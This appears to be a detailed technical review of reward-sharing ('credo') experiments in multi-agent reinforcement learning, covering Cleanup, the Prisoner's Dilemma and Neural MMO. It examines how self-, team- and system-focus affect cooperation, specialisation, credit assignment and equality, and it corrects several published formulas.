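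The means over eight runs show the advantage over full common interest without the apple counts, but the explanation for that advantage depends on those counts. If many runs ended with other divisions of labour, comparing four cleaners with two describes only part of what self-focus and team-focus changed.

Picking the best of 21 credos after seeing the results is also somewhat risky, because the top credo is likely to owe part of its score to chance. This matters little for high team-focus, since four of the five best credos had it: (0, 1, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The fifth, (0.2, 0, 0.8), has no grid neighbour among the best five, so by itself it is weaker evidence that slight self-focus helps.

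### Equality before and after sharing

Both Waterloo studies report that the most productive populations were also highly equal. But they measure equality after rewards are shared, which does not show how unevenly the agents picked apples.

If all pickers pick the same number of apples, equality in apples picked equals the share of agents that pick. The table below gives both kinds of equality for idealised versions of the role patterns described above. Neither study reports these figures.

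| Arrangement | Pickers | Equality in apples picked | Equality after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full common interest | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 4 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 2/3, one cleaner on each team | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3/2, both cleaners on different teams | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Credo (0.2, 0.8, 0), same roles as 3/2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| No sharing, five equal free-riders | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

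The third column applies if credo is only a motive, and the last column applies if it is a transfer. In the third column, full common interest has the most unequal outcome in the table and selfishness has the most equal, though mostly in the sense that the selfish agents all have little.

With three teams of two, sharing within teams cannot stop one team from leaving the cleaning to the other two, because the river needs only two cleaners. Radke and colleagues found that both members of one team picked apples while the other teams each supplied a cleaner. If each picker collected 600 apples, members of the free-riding team would each receive 600 and everyone else 300. In effect, the social dilemma has moved from individuals to teams. Two teams of three can avoid it by supplying one cleaner each, which would explain why Radke and colleagues found less inequality in 2/3 than in 3/2.

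### Independent comparisons

The best independent test is the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, in which seven agents earned almost twice as much with the half-way mixture as with common reward. Guo and colleagues also tried two other mixtures. The middle column shows each weight converted into credo.

| Weight on another's reward, relative to own | Equivalent credo | Return in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
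| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.30, 0, 0.70) | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | (0.125, 0, 0.875) | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | (0.05, 0, 0.95) | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 970 ± 90 |

All three mixtures have average returns 30 to 84 per cent higher than full common interest, a larger gap than in the Waterloo experiments. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations. The result for the 0.75 mixture varied so much that its advantage is uncertain, but the half-way mixture is well above full common interest. Under the Waterloo credo (0.2, 0, 0.8), the corresponding weight is 0.4, between the two mixtures with the clearest gains. This makes it much less likely that the lone peak in the 2023 study was due to luck. Radke and colleagues changed the self-focus in steps of 0.2, so they may also have missed a better credo between 0 and 0.2.

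Guo and colleagues suggest that some individual incentive makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions led to reward. They do not report how many agents cleaned and how many picked, so their result confirms the gap but not the explanation based on surplus cleaners.

Another result in the benchmark seems to contradict this one. Returns kept rising as agents were given a more altruistic social value orientation, a preferred split of reward between themselves and others, going from 0 to 1,411 at the most altruistic setting. But even the most altruistic agents count their own apples in full, because the altruistic preference is an additional term. They therefore keep an individual incentive that full common interest removes, and they earned more than agents with common reward.

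Willis and colleagues estimate that in the Melting Pot version of the game, seven agents can each keep at least a quarter of their own reward, while full common interest would leave each with a seventh. Complete sharing is therefore unnecessary there too, though this does not show that it is harmful. Their gradual training of the agents was also a precaution against poor learning under a shared reward.

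*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) finds that methods relying heavily on individual reward fail in a four-agent version of Cleanup, as does one existing method for balancing individual and collective goals. A new method that adjusts for conflicts between these goals achieved a higher geometric mean of the agents' rewards, and a higher reward for the worst-off agent, than the alternatives.

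These studies support the finding that agents in Cleanup need to share a good deal, and Guo and colleagues' results support the finding that sharing everything can be too much. None of the studies divides the agents into teams, so the Waterloo experiments are still the only evidence for the advantage of 2/3 and 3/2.

### Is specialisation a success or a failure?

Radke and colleagues see the split into cleaners and pickers as an achievement because agents discover the roles their team needs from a shared reward alone. They point out that people who put together sports teams look for members with different abilities.

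McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They write that specialisation "represents a failure of training to generate generalized policies". An agent that has learned only to clean will clean whatever the rest of its group does, even among five other cleaners. It also does the work while others eat the apples.

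Specialising was much riskier in their experiments, which trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. If a third of such a population only cleaned and the rest only picked, about 11 per cent of groups would have no cleaner and another 34 per cent would have just one. The six Waterloo agents always played together, so a rigid division of labour did not disadvantage them. They might do badly if a cleaner broke down or a new agent joined, but Radke and colleagues did not test this.

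McKee and colleagues gave their agents social value orientations, written as angles, which set each agent's target for sharing reward. The target is all the reward for itself at 0°, as much as the others get on average at 45°, and all the reward for the others at 90°. In Cleanup, populations in which every agent had the same angle earned almost nothing at 0° and 45°, and 564 at 90°. Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° earned 1,939. In the uniformly altruistic populations, the reward went to a small proportion of the agents.

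McKee and colleagues attribute the better result to diversity. But the mixed populations were also less altruistic on average, and they did not test a population in which every agent had an angle of 75°. Some of the gain may have come from the lower average angle. An agent at 90° comes closest to its ideal when others eat and it doesn't, so it has a reason to stay out of the orchard, much like the surplus cleaners under full common interest. In their other game, where agents must avoid overharvesting, the uniformly altruistic populations did best.

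*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence that specialisation can lower total reward as well as equality. In its experiments, pairs of agents were trained in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Agents that shared all their reward split into one cleaner and one free-rider in all ten runs. Agents whose objective included both the other's reward and a fair distribution shared the cleaning in nine of ten runs. They earned about 70 per cent more than the reward-sharing agents, although both kinds of pair did nearly the same amount of cleaning.

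Group size may explain part of the disagreement. In a group of six specialists, two can clean the river, which was the best division in the Waterloo game. Two specialists can only split evenly, so half the population cleans whether or not the river needs it. Agents that do both jobs can divide their time in any proportion. Wei and colleagues' better pairs also looked further ahead and had a preference for fairness, so doing both jobs does not account for all of their advantage.

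*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* provides the most recent evidence, from groups of five agents. It tested nine kinds of learner with some concern for others. With eight of them, the group split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did between 71 and 100 per cent of the cleaning. The comparison below covers three of the nine kinds over eight runs. Scores count the apples each agent collected, before any sharing.

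| Kind of learner | Apples picked by the group | Apples of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 |
| Values the others' actual rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 |
| Values the others' rewards as it estimates them | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 |
| Dislikes inequality, using its own estimates | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 |

In the most productive group in the table, the poorest agent got nothing throughout training. The inequality-averse agents each took roughly a fifth of the apples and shared the cleaning much more evenly. They picked 12 per cent fewer apples than the most productive group, but the uncertainty in the two averages is larger than the difference. With five agents, then, specialisation increased output modestly at most, and it left the cleaners with fewer apples.

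## Group size and the problem of telling whose action earned the reward

When six Cleanup agents shared all their rewards, too many stayed at the river to clean, although one of them could probably have raised everyone's reward by leaving. Radke and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused the reward it received. Their 2023 study of team size describes two opposing effects. Sharing rewards with teammates can give an agent a return on useful work, such as cleaning, that brings it no reward directly. But each extra teammate also adds reward unrelated to the agent's own actions. Both effects are probably real, but the study's two theorems do not establish them.

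### How teammates make unpaid work pay

Radke and colleagues illustrate the first effect with a game that has only two places. An agent that visits the first place turns on a switch and earns nothing. An agent in the second place earns a reward r if the switch is on, and collecting the reward turns the switch off. The two places correspond to the river and the orchard in Cleanup.

A lone agent has to go back and forth, and earns r on every second step. An agent in a team of n can stay at the switch and receive r/n whenever a teammate collects. If ζ is the chance that a given teammate is not collecting, the chance that at least one teammate is collecting is

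$$1-\zeta^{\,n-1}$$

This chance approaches 1 as the team grows. According to the first theorem, a larger team therefore makes an agent more likely to receive a reward while it does unpaid work. Radke and colleagues infer that agents will learn to do this work more often.

An agent receives the same share of its teammates' rewards even when it stands idle. It learns to prefer going to the switch that lets teammates collect rewards only if doing so brings it more reward than going elsewhere. A visit makes a difference if a teammate is waiting to collect and nobody else has turned on the switch. In a larger team, a teammate is more likely to be waiting, but someone else is also more likely to have turned on the switch.

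The experiments used a version called 4-States, which adds two places where nothing happens. The table covers the case where every agent picks one of the four places at random, as at the start of training, so ζ is 3/4.

| Team size | Chance that a teammate is in the paying place | Average gain from visiting the switch instead of an idle place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.125r |
| 4 | 58% | 0.105r |
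| 8 | 87% | 0.039r |
| 16 | 99% | 0.004r |

The last column is not from the paper. It counts only reward collected in the same step and ignores switches left on from earlier steps. The probability in the theorem keeps rising with team size, but the gain from which an agent could learn to use the switch peaks at two or three agents and then almost disappears.

In the experiment, a single team of Q-learners played 50 trials of 1,000 episodes, and the team size doubled from one setting to the next. The researchers scored each team against the best it could do without random moves. A lone agent reached 25.2 per cent of its optimum and a pair reached 66.5 per cent, while larger teams fell further short. Exploration and slips made about a third of all moves random, so no team could have come close to 100 per cent.

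An agent moving at random would be in the place that gives the reward on a quarter of its steps, and the switch would be on for half of those. It would earn r/8 per step, exactly 25 per cent of the optimum, so the lone learner seems to have learned almost nothing. A pair moving at random would reach 28 or 29 per cent of the optimum, so the pair had learned a lot.

The lone agent may struggle because its reward is delayed. Visiting the switch earns a reward only on a later step, and the agent cannot see whether the switch is on. A teammate already waiting where the reward is collected removes most of the delay. This explains the benefit of a first teammate better than the theorem does, but it is still unclear why the lone agent did so badly, since Q-learning can usually pass value back over a single step.

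Agents in larger teams visited the switch too often and collected too rarely. They also assigned similar values to all their moves. Near-random play would produce this pattern, because one agent at the switch is enough for a team of any size.

### Where the second theorem goes wrong

The second theorem, which concerns the harm that teammates can do, states that the information in a team's behaviour converges to zero as the team grows. Radke and colleagues measure the information in an action by how much the action changes the probabilities of different returns. They call a game information-sparse if, at the start of learning, either the average of this information or its variance across situations and actions is below a small threshold.

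The proof begins with the variance of the team's mean reward. If each agent's reward varies independently with variance σ², the variance of the mean is σ²/n. The paper gives it as σ²/√n, apparently a mix-up with the standard deviation, σ/√n. This error is harmless because both expressions fall to zero as n grows. The assumption of independence matters more. A single switch or river affects everyone's reward at once, and when rewards rise and fall together, the variance of their mean need not fall to zero.

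The proof's next step has a more serious problem. It treats the mean reward as normally distributed and concludes that its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls to zero along with its variance. But the entropy of a normal distribution goes to minus infinity as its variance approaches zero, and its value depends on the units of the reward. Apples also come in whole numbers, and dividing a whole-number total by n only relabels the possible outcomes, which leaves the entropy unchanged. If each agent earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the entropy of the team's mean rises with team size, from 1 bit for one agent to 1.5 bits for two and 2.3 bits for six.

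The definition of an information-sparse game has a flaw too. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each action carries one bit of information, so the variance is zero and the game counts as information-sparse, even though it is very easy to learn. The paper's rule for the best team size, which is to choose the largest team that stays above both thresholds, has the same flaw.

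### A repair based on signal and noise

The conclusion that large teams learn more slowly can be recovered without entropy. Suppose that an agent's choice between two actions changes the team's total reward by Δ, and that each teammate's reward varies independently with standard deviation σ. The choice changes the team's mean by Δ/n, while the teammates add noise of σ√(n−1)/n. The ratio of signal to noise is

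$$\frac{\Delta/n}{\sigma\sqrt{n-1}/n}=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Learning is harder in a larger team because the luck of more teammates enters the average reward. The smaller size of each share doesn't add to the difficulty, since dividing by n shrinks the signal and the noise equally. The number of trials an agent needs to tell the two actions apart is proportional to the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, and therefore to n − 1. An agent in a team of six needs five times as many trials as an agent in a team of two, and an agent in a team of 30 needs 29 times as many.

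Because these numbers are finite, noise of this kind only slows learning. Radke and colleagues, however, write that the second theorem means agents in a team may fail to converge on the best joint behaviour even with unlimited computation. Independent learners can fail to converge, but this is because they all change at once.

In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) also found that the variance of an agent's learning signal grows with group size. They express this variance as a part due to the agent's own exploration plus N − 1 times a part due to each other agent, where N is the number of agents. In a one-step game where agents shared the cost of overcrowded resources, they measured a rise from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

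In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) found the same trend in groups of small language models that answered mathematics problems. A router chose one answer from each group, and only that answer was graded. In groups of three, shared reward was about 2.4 times as noisy as an estimate of an agent's own contribution. The ratio rose to about 7 in groups of six and 11 in groups of nine, growing slightly faster than n − 1, where n is the group size.

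The growth can also be much faster. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes an artificial cooperative game in which the chance that a single sample moves the agents' behaviour in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

There is also a sound argument from information. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider n agents that each have one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0. A learner that sees only the average reward gets one of n + 1 possible values per trial, but it has to find the right one of 2ⁿ combinations of actions. To come within 0.05 of the best average, it needs at least

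$$\frac{0.32\,n-\ln 4}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials in the worst case. A learner that sees each agent's own reward needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of n. For 100,000 traffic lights, an example that Bagnell and Ng use, the bound for average reward is about 2,800 trials. For six agents it is less than one trial, so it cannot explain what happened in Cleanup.

They also trained agents to restart computers in a network where one failure makes others more likely. Agents learned much faster from their own computer's reward alone than from the global reward, but agents that learn this way are not guaranteed to reach the best joint solution.

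### What self-focus does for six agents

For six Cleanup agents, moving from full common interest to the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) raises the weight on an agent's own reward from 0.17 to 0.33 and lowers the weight on each other agent's reward from 0.17 to 0.13. Radke and Tilbury describe this as recovering a stronger reward signal, which is true of picking apples but not of cleaning.

The table below applies the signal-to-noise calculation to both jobs. It assumes that the rewards of the five other agents vary independently by the same amount, that the agent's own reward does not vary, and that the five others share the extra apples from cleaning equally. Trial counts are multiples of the number needed under full common interest.

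| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Trials to learn the value of picking | Trials to learn the value of cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.16 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), teams of two | 0.2 | 5 |

With slight self-focus, agents learn picking about six times faster. If the agent's own reward varies as much as the others', the figures for this credo become 0.3 for picking and 1.9 for cleaning, so cleaning becomes harder to learn. A change that favours picking suits a population with more cleaners than it needs, but could do harm in a game with too few volunteers.

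Teams of two make cleaning much harder to learn, because a cleaner gets credit only for the apples that its one teammate picks. Yet three teams of two found the best division of labour, probably because the first cleaners have a very large effect. No apples grow when the river is too dirty, so agents can learn from even a noisy signal that somebody has to clean. A third or fourth cleaner adds much less, and agents in small teams are unlikely to notice that benefit, which may be part of why small teams do well in Cleanup.

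Radke and Tilbury make another mistake when they restate the case for sharing. They give the chance that at least one of N agents earns a reward as 1 − Pᴺ, where P is the chance that a given agent earns one, but it should be 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. With two agents and P = 0.1, their formula gives 99 per cent and the correct one gives 19 per cent. Both approach certainty as the population grows, but when rewards are rare, the published formula makes a first teammate look far more useful than it is.

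### Larger teams in Cleanup and Neural MMO

Radke and colleagues also trained single teams of different sizes in Cleanup, with ten runs per size. The mean reward was highest for teams of two and four, in which half the agents cleaned and half picked. Teams of three had two cleaners and only one picker. The mean reward fell as teams grew beyond four agents.

Maps of where the agents earned their reward show that roles began to overlap as teams grew. In a team of four, one cleaner worked in the upper half of the river and the other in the lower half. A team of six had three cleaners, but two worked in the same half, so the third cleaner produced few extra apples. Agents also chose their actions more randomly as teams grew beyond two members.

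The researchers report that teams of six consistently had three cleaners and three pickers, whereas the most common split in 2022 was four cleaners and two pickers. The difference suggests that the exact number of surplus cleaners depends on details of training.

Neural MMO is a larger game in which agents search a wide map for food and water. Each agent uses 0.02 of each per step and gains 0.1 when it harvests. It earns a reward when its scarcer resource increases, so an agent that gathers only water soon stops earning. A lone agent stayed in the barren centre of the map and earned nothing. Teams of two, three and four did best by dividing food and water between them. In teams of five or more, agents got in each other's way, and in a team of nine, two wandered back to the centre.

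These results resemble the small-team advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither Cleanup nor Neural MMO isolates credit assignment. Each population consisted of a single team, so larger teams also meant more agents on the map. If an orchard can produce at most 2,400 apples in an episode, four agents can average 600 each but eight can average only 300, however well they work together. Part of the decline in Cleanup could therefore be due to crowding. The Neural MMO map was big enough for agents to avoid each other, but teammates shared food and water as well as reward, so a second agent made the task easier by letting each specialise in one resource.

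The earlier Cleanup experiments are better evidence on this point, because they kept the population at six and changed only who shared with whom.

### Would better credit assignment remove the advantage?

If noisy credit is the reason that full common interest falls short, a method that gives each agent a clearer signal should close the gap. Researchers have developed several for populations that share one goal:

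- Difference rewards give an agent the group's reward minus what the group would have earned without it.
- Counterfactual baselines subtract an estimate of what the group would have earned if the agent had acted differently.
- Value decomposition trains one value for the whole group and splits it into a value for each agent. In its simplest form, VDN, the agents' values add up to the group's.
- Centralised training lets the learners use information about the whole game during training, although each agent later acts on its own observations. MAPPO, a version of PPO, works this way.

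Radke and colleagues object that value decomposition needs a fully cooperative population, access to every agent's learning algorithm and a separate training phase, none of which is available when agents are built independently. This shows only that teams are useful where better methods are unavailable. With such methods, a fully cooperative population might no longer do worse than teams, but Radke and colleagues did not test any of them.

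The evidence from other games is mixed. In the mathematics experiments, Ben-Gal and Tong compared shared reward with signals that subtract an estimate of what the group would have earned without the agent. These signals have the same average effect as shared reward, so they can help only by reducing noise. They brought no advantage with three agents, but with nine, agents trained on these signals beat those trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the best learning rate for shared reward, performance collapsed in 4 of 10 agents trained on shared reward and in none trained on these signals. Cleanup's six agents fall between these two group sizes, but the nine language models did not have to coordinate with one another.

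Centralised training alone helped little in a cloud-computing task where agents assigned jobs to servers. Yang and Liu compared MAPPO with independent PPO and with their own method. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Agents | Independent PPO | MAPPO | Yang and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −23.0 | −21.6 | −11.0 |
| 10 | −28.7 | −29.4 | −9.7 |

Their method uses a mathematical model of the system to calculate a desirable state, such as a balanced load across servers. Each agent then learns partly from whether its own action moved the system towards that state. Training succeeded with up to 1,500 agents, and from 200 agents upwards the method outperformed a standard scheduling rule that had information on every server. Large populations can therefore learn to pursue a common goal if each agent gets a clear signal, but the designer must already know roughly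 what a good outcome looks like. In Cleanup, that would mean telling the agents how many cleaners they need.

Yang and Liu argue that value decomposition and counterfactual baselines still suffer from noise that grows with the population, but their experiments do not include those methods. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) divides the variance of an agent's learning signal into parts due to the state of the game, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action, and shows that a baseline reduces only the last part. In Cleanup, a baseline can subtract the reward from an apple that a teammate happens to collect, because that reward is the same whatever the agent does, but it cannot remove the variation that arises because cleaning is valuable when few others clean and nearly worthless when many do. This dependence on what others do also makes Cleanup a poor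 fit for VDN, which assumes that the agents' values add up.

The most direct test would be to train six Cleanup agents on difference rewards, which would give them the same incentives as full common interest but with less noise. If they settled on two cleaners, credit assignment would be the main reason that full sharing fell short. If they still had three or four, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps slow exploration or roles that the agents fixed too early. Software for a related comparison exists, since the benchmark by Guo and colleagues includes VDN, MAPPO and Clean Up.

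### When altruists get stuck

Agents that know exactly what their actions contribute can still end up in a poor arrangement if improving it would require several of them to change at once. Game theorists measure this with the price of anarchy, which compares the total cost of the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability makes the same comparison for the best equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) models players who each minimise a weighted sum of their own cost (weight 1 − α) and everyone's total cost (weight α).

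Altruism can make the worst equilibria worse. Suppose six players share a connection that costs 100, although another that costs 1 would serve them all. A selfish player would switch, because switching alone cuts its own cost from 16.7 to 1. A fully altruistic player would stay, because the other five would still need the expensive connection and the total cost would rise from 100 to 101. If all six are fully altruistic, they therefore keep paying a total of 100.

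A partly altruistic player switches if the expensive connection costs more than n/(1 − α), which is 10 for six players with α = 0.4. This threshold matches the general bound that Chen and colleagues prove for such cost-sharing games, which grows without limit as players approach complete altruism. In a population of six, α = 0.4 corresponds to the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8), since both make a player count another's result 0.4 times as much as its own. In this game, a little self-interest gets the group off an expensive connection that players with fully common interests would keep using.

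In congestion games, players choose resources, such as roads, that get slower as more players use them. When delays grow linearly with use, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0) to 3 for fully altruistic ones (α = 1). The upper bound on the price of stability falls from 2 to 1 over the same range. Altruism makes more arrangements stable, both better and worse ones, so the outcome depends more on which equilibrium the players reach.

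This effect depends on the type of game. When every player chooses just one resource from the same set, altruism lowers the price of anarchy from 4/3 to 1. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes a similar improvement in games with infinitely many players who each have a negligible effect. In games where players choose resources to provide value to the group, the bound on the price of anarchy stays at 2 however altruistic they are. Chen and colleagues also cite work on coalitions whose members minimise their joint cost, as fully team-focused agents do. In some road and computer networks, these coalitions reach worse equilibria than selfish players do.

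None of these bounds applies directly to Cleanup, where cleaners create a benefit instead of sharing a cost. The surplus cleaners in the Waterloo experiments were probably not in a trap of this kind, because one of them could have improved the result by switching alone. But Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup does contain such a trap, because it needs at least three cleaners. When nobody is cleaning, a single agent gains nothing by starting, even if it receives an equal share of everyone's reward and knows exactly what its action contributes.

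## Agents with different credos and agents that adjust their own

In the credo experiments described so far, every agent had the same fixed credo. A designer who trains the whole population can arrange this, but separate manufacturers could each choose their own weights. Radke and colleagues left open what happens when credos differ and whether agents can learn a good credo for themselves. Radke studied the first question in his thesis, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. He and Kyle Tilbury, also at Waterloo, then studied the second in Cleanup.

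### Choosing a credo is itself a social dilemma

Suppose 25 agents with different owners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. All of them cooperate, so each earns 4 per game. One owner then makes its agent fully self-focused, and the agent learns to defect and earns 5 per game. If agents meet at random, each of the others faces the defector in one game in 24 and earns −1 instead of 4 in that game, which lowers their average to about 3.79.

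Every owner has the same temptation, and if all of them give in, every agent earns 0. If only one owner kept a cooperative agent, that owner would get −1 per game. The possible payoffs from choosing a credo are therefore 5, 4, 0 and −1, the same as in the original game, so if separate owners set the weights, the dilemma moves from the agents' play to the owners' choice of credo.

Defection is tempting only if it is judged by the agent's own payoff. A fully system-focused agent loses by defecting, so by its own standard it has no reason to become selfish. Any method that lets agents choose their credo must therefore specify what they are trying to maximise when they choose.

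The other agents cannot easily punish a single selfish agent. They see only which team a counterpart belongs to, so they cannot stop helping the defector without also defecting against its four teammates. This may be why the lone defector in the 2023 experiments did not end cooperation among the rest.

### Whole teams with different credos

In his thesis, Radke gave different credos to whole teams. The population again had five teams of five, but each team was now fully self-focused, fully team-focused or fully system-focused. For example, a population could have one self-focused team, three team-focused teams and one system-focused team. There are 21 possible combinations. He used the same nine environments as before.

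Radke reports that team-focused agents learned not to let selfish agents exploit them and to cooperate with team-focused agents on other teams. The next table shows how this behaviour affects average payoffs per game in the example population, with b = 5, c = 1 and an equal chance of meeting each team. The payoffs are calculated from the rules, not taken from the thesis, and assume that selfish agents always defect and system-focused agents always cooperate.

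| How team-focused agents behave | Selfish team | Team-focused teams | System-focused team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Defect only against the selfish team | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Defect against all outsiders | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The second row is closest to what Radke describes. Selfish agents earn little there because only the system-focused team still helps them. Even in the first row, the selfish team earns no more than the 4 it would get if it cooperated like everyone else, since its members also defect against each other. A team that turns selfish does much worse than a single agent that turns selfish inside a cooperative team.

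These results also bear on why team-focused agents help outsiders. In a team of five, an agent loses 0.2 by helping an outsider, whether that outsider is selfish or cooperative. Despite this equal incentive to defect, the agents treated selfish and cooperative teams differently. An agent that was only carrying over a habit learned with its teammates would help both.

The idea that agents change together is a slightly better explanation. A team that always defects never becomes more cooperative, so an agent's own cooperation can coincide with periods of higher reward only through its teammates' games. In a population with one selfish team, the necessary margin then rises from about 6 percentage points to about 8. This increase is in the right direction but seems too small to explain the difference by itself.

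### How agents adjust their own credo

Radke and Tilbury gave each Cleanup agent two learners. A fast learner, trained with PPO, decides how to move, clean and pick apples, while a slow learner changes the agent's credo. The fast learner never observes the credo, so each change affects it only through its reward.

Once credos can differ, the original sharing formula no longer balances, so Radke and Tilbury replaced it with this one:

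$$R_i^{\text{cr}} = \psi_i R_i + \frac{\varphi_i}{\sum_{j \in T_i}\varphi_j}\sum_{j \in T_i}\varphi_j R_j + \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_{j}\omega_j}\sum_{j}\omega_j R_j$$

Each agent keeps a fraction ψ of the reward it earns, puts a fraction φ into a pot for its team and puts a fraction ω into a pot for the whole population. It then receives a share of the team's pot in proportion to its φ and a share of the population's pot in proportion to its ω. An agent with twice the system-focus (ω) of another gets twice as much from the population's pot, however little it earned itself.

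If all credos are equal, this matches the original formula. In the earlier example with one selfish agent and five system-focused ones, an apple is now worth 1 in total, whoever picks it. The selfish agent keeps the whole of any apple it picks, and the other five share each of theirs equally among themselves.

The slow learner uses Q-learning, and its state is the agent's current credo. As in the 2023 study, there are 21 possible credos. The learner has seven actions. Six move 0.2 from one credo weight to another, and one changes nothing. It picks an action at random one time in five. Its reward is the agent's average credo reward over the next 96 episodes, so each agent chooses its credo to increase its own reward after sharing, not the population's.

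The slow and fast learners both update once every 96 episodes, so each credo lasts for a single update of the agent's behaviour. The reward that follows a change of credo therefore depends mostly on how the new weights divide the apples the agents were already picking. Any benefit from better behaviour comes later, and the slow learner has to connect it to a choice it made many updates earlier.

### Who gains from a change of credo

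The formula shows which credo changes immediately increase an agent's reward. Suppose all six agents start with full system-focus, two of them pick 700 apples each, and the other four clean, so every agent receives a reward of 233. One agent then moves 0.2 from system-focus to self-focus, and nobody changes behaviour. The figures below are not in the paper.

| Agent that changes its credo | Its reward before | Its reward after | Each other agent's reward after |
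|---|---|---|---|
| A picker | 233 | 314 | 217 |
| A cleaner | 233 | 193 | 241 |

A picker gains by keeping more of its apples, but a cleaner has none to keep. The cleaner therefore does best with full system-focus, which gives it the largest share of the common pot. The one run that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail partly fits this pattern. On one team that divided the work throughout, the cleaner kept a higher system-focus and the picker had slightly more self-focus.

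The same incentive could also destroy the arrangement. A picker that becomes fully self-focused keeps all 700 of its apples, while the other five agents receive 140 each. If the second picker does the same, the cleaners get nothing and have no reason to keep cleaning. The method does not prevent this outcome, although the tuned populations did not reach it. An idle agent can also claim as much from the pot as a cleaner with the same weights.

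Starting from full selfishness would be harder still. If only one agent puts reward into a pot, it gets all of it back, so sharing alone does not change its reward. At least two agents must contribute to the same pot before any reward changes hands, and if their weights are equal, the one that earns more loses reward by sharing. Radke and Tilbury planned to test populations that start out selfish, team-focused or with random credos. In the published experiment, all agents started with full system-focus, where pickers gain immediately by moving towards self-focus.

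### What the self-tuning agents achieved

The experiment had six agents in three teams of two. It compared self-tuning agents with agents that had a fixed credo, either full team-focus or full system-focus, and ran each condition four times. A newer version of the training software made the agents learn more gradually than in earlier studies, so Radke and Tilbury doubled the length of each run to 320 million steps.

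By the end, the self-tuning agents had a mean population reward of 320, 21 per cent more than the 264 under fixed full system-focus. Fixed team-focus still did better. Radke and Tilbury had treated it as the upper limit because it was among the best credos in the 2023 study, and they suggest that longer training might have closed the gap.

In the run described in detail, three agents at first cleaned and three picked apples. In the second half, one cleaner, agent 4, switched to picking, which produced the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. Before the switch, agent 4 had been partly self-focused and partly team-focused for a period. During that period its teammate, already a picker, contributed nothing to the team's shared reward.

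Radke and Tilbury suggest that agent 4 may have started picking because its teammate did not support it. More precisely, under their formula, an agent whose teammate has no team-focus gets back everything it contributes to the team's pot, so its team-focus works exactly like self-focus. Agent 4 was therefore more selfish in effect than its credo implies, and picking had become more attractive to it.

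But it is less clear that agent 4 had learned to choose this credo. By the calculation above, a cleaner loses reward as soon as it gives up system-focus, so the change may have started as one of the slow learner's random moves. Each of the six agents acts at random in one update out of five, so at least one of them does so in about three updates out of four.

The experiment with self-tuning agents had no control in which credos changed at random, and this is a serious gap. The agents started from a credo already known to be poor, and every possible move from it adds self-focus or team-focus. In the 2023 study, a fixed self-focus of 0.2 was enough to raise the reward by a third. Random changes might therefore have helped too, at least at first, though they could also have led the agents to much more selfish credos. Without that comparison, the 21 per cent gain shows that changing credos can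 beat full sharing, but not how much the slow learner contributed.

Radke and Tilbury mention D3C, a 2022 method by Ian Gemp and colleagues for changing how agents share reward during learning. They say it relies on random perturbations of the sharing parameters and has no defined teams. Their experiments do not include D3C, which would have been a useful comparison.

The self-tuning agents also had slightly higher equality than the fixed team-focused ones. Radke and Tilbury acknowledge that the starting credo probably affected this, because agents that begin with full system-focus begin with perfect equality. As in the earlier Cleanup studies, equality is calculated from reward after sharing.

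### Giving learned credos to new agents

In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) repeated the experiment with slightly longer runs. This time the self-tuning agents earned 34.2 per cent more than agents with fixed full system-focus. They again earned slightly less than fixed team-focused agents, but with noticeably higher equality.

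Tilbury and Radke then gave six new agents the different credos that the original six had learned, kept those credos fixed, and had the new agents learn to play from scratch. The new agents earned the highest mean reward that Tilbury and Radke had seen in Cleanup. It was only slightly higher than the team-focused population's, but the rewards were spread much more equally among the agents.

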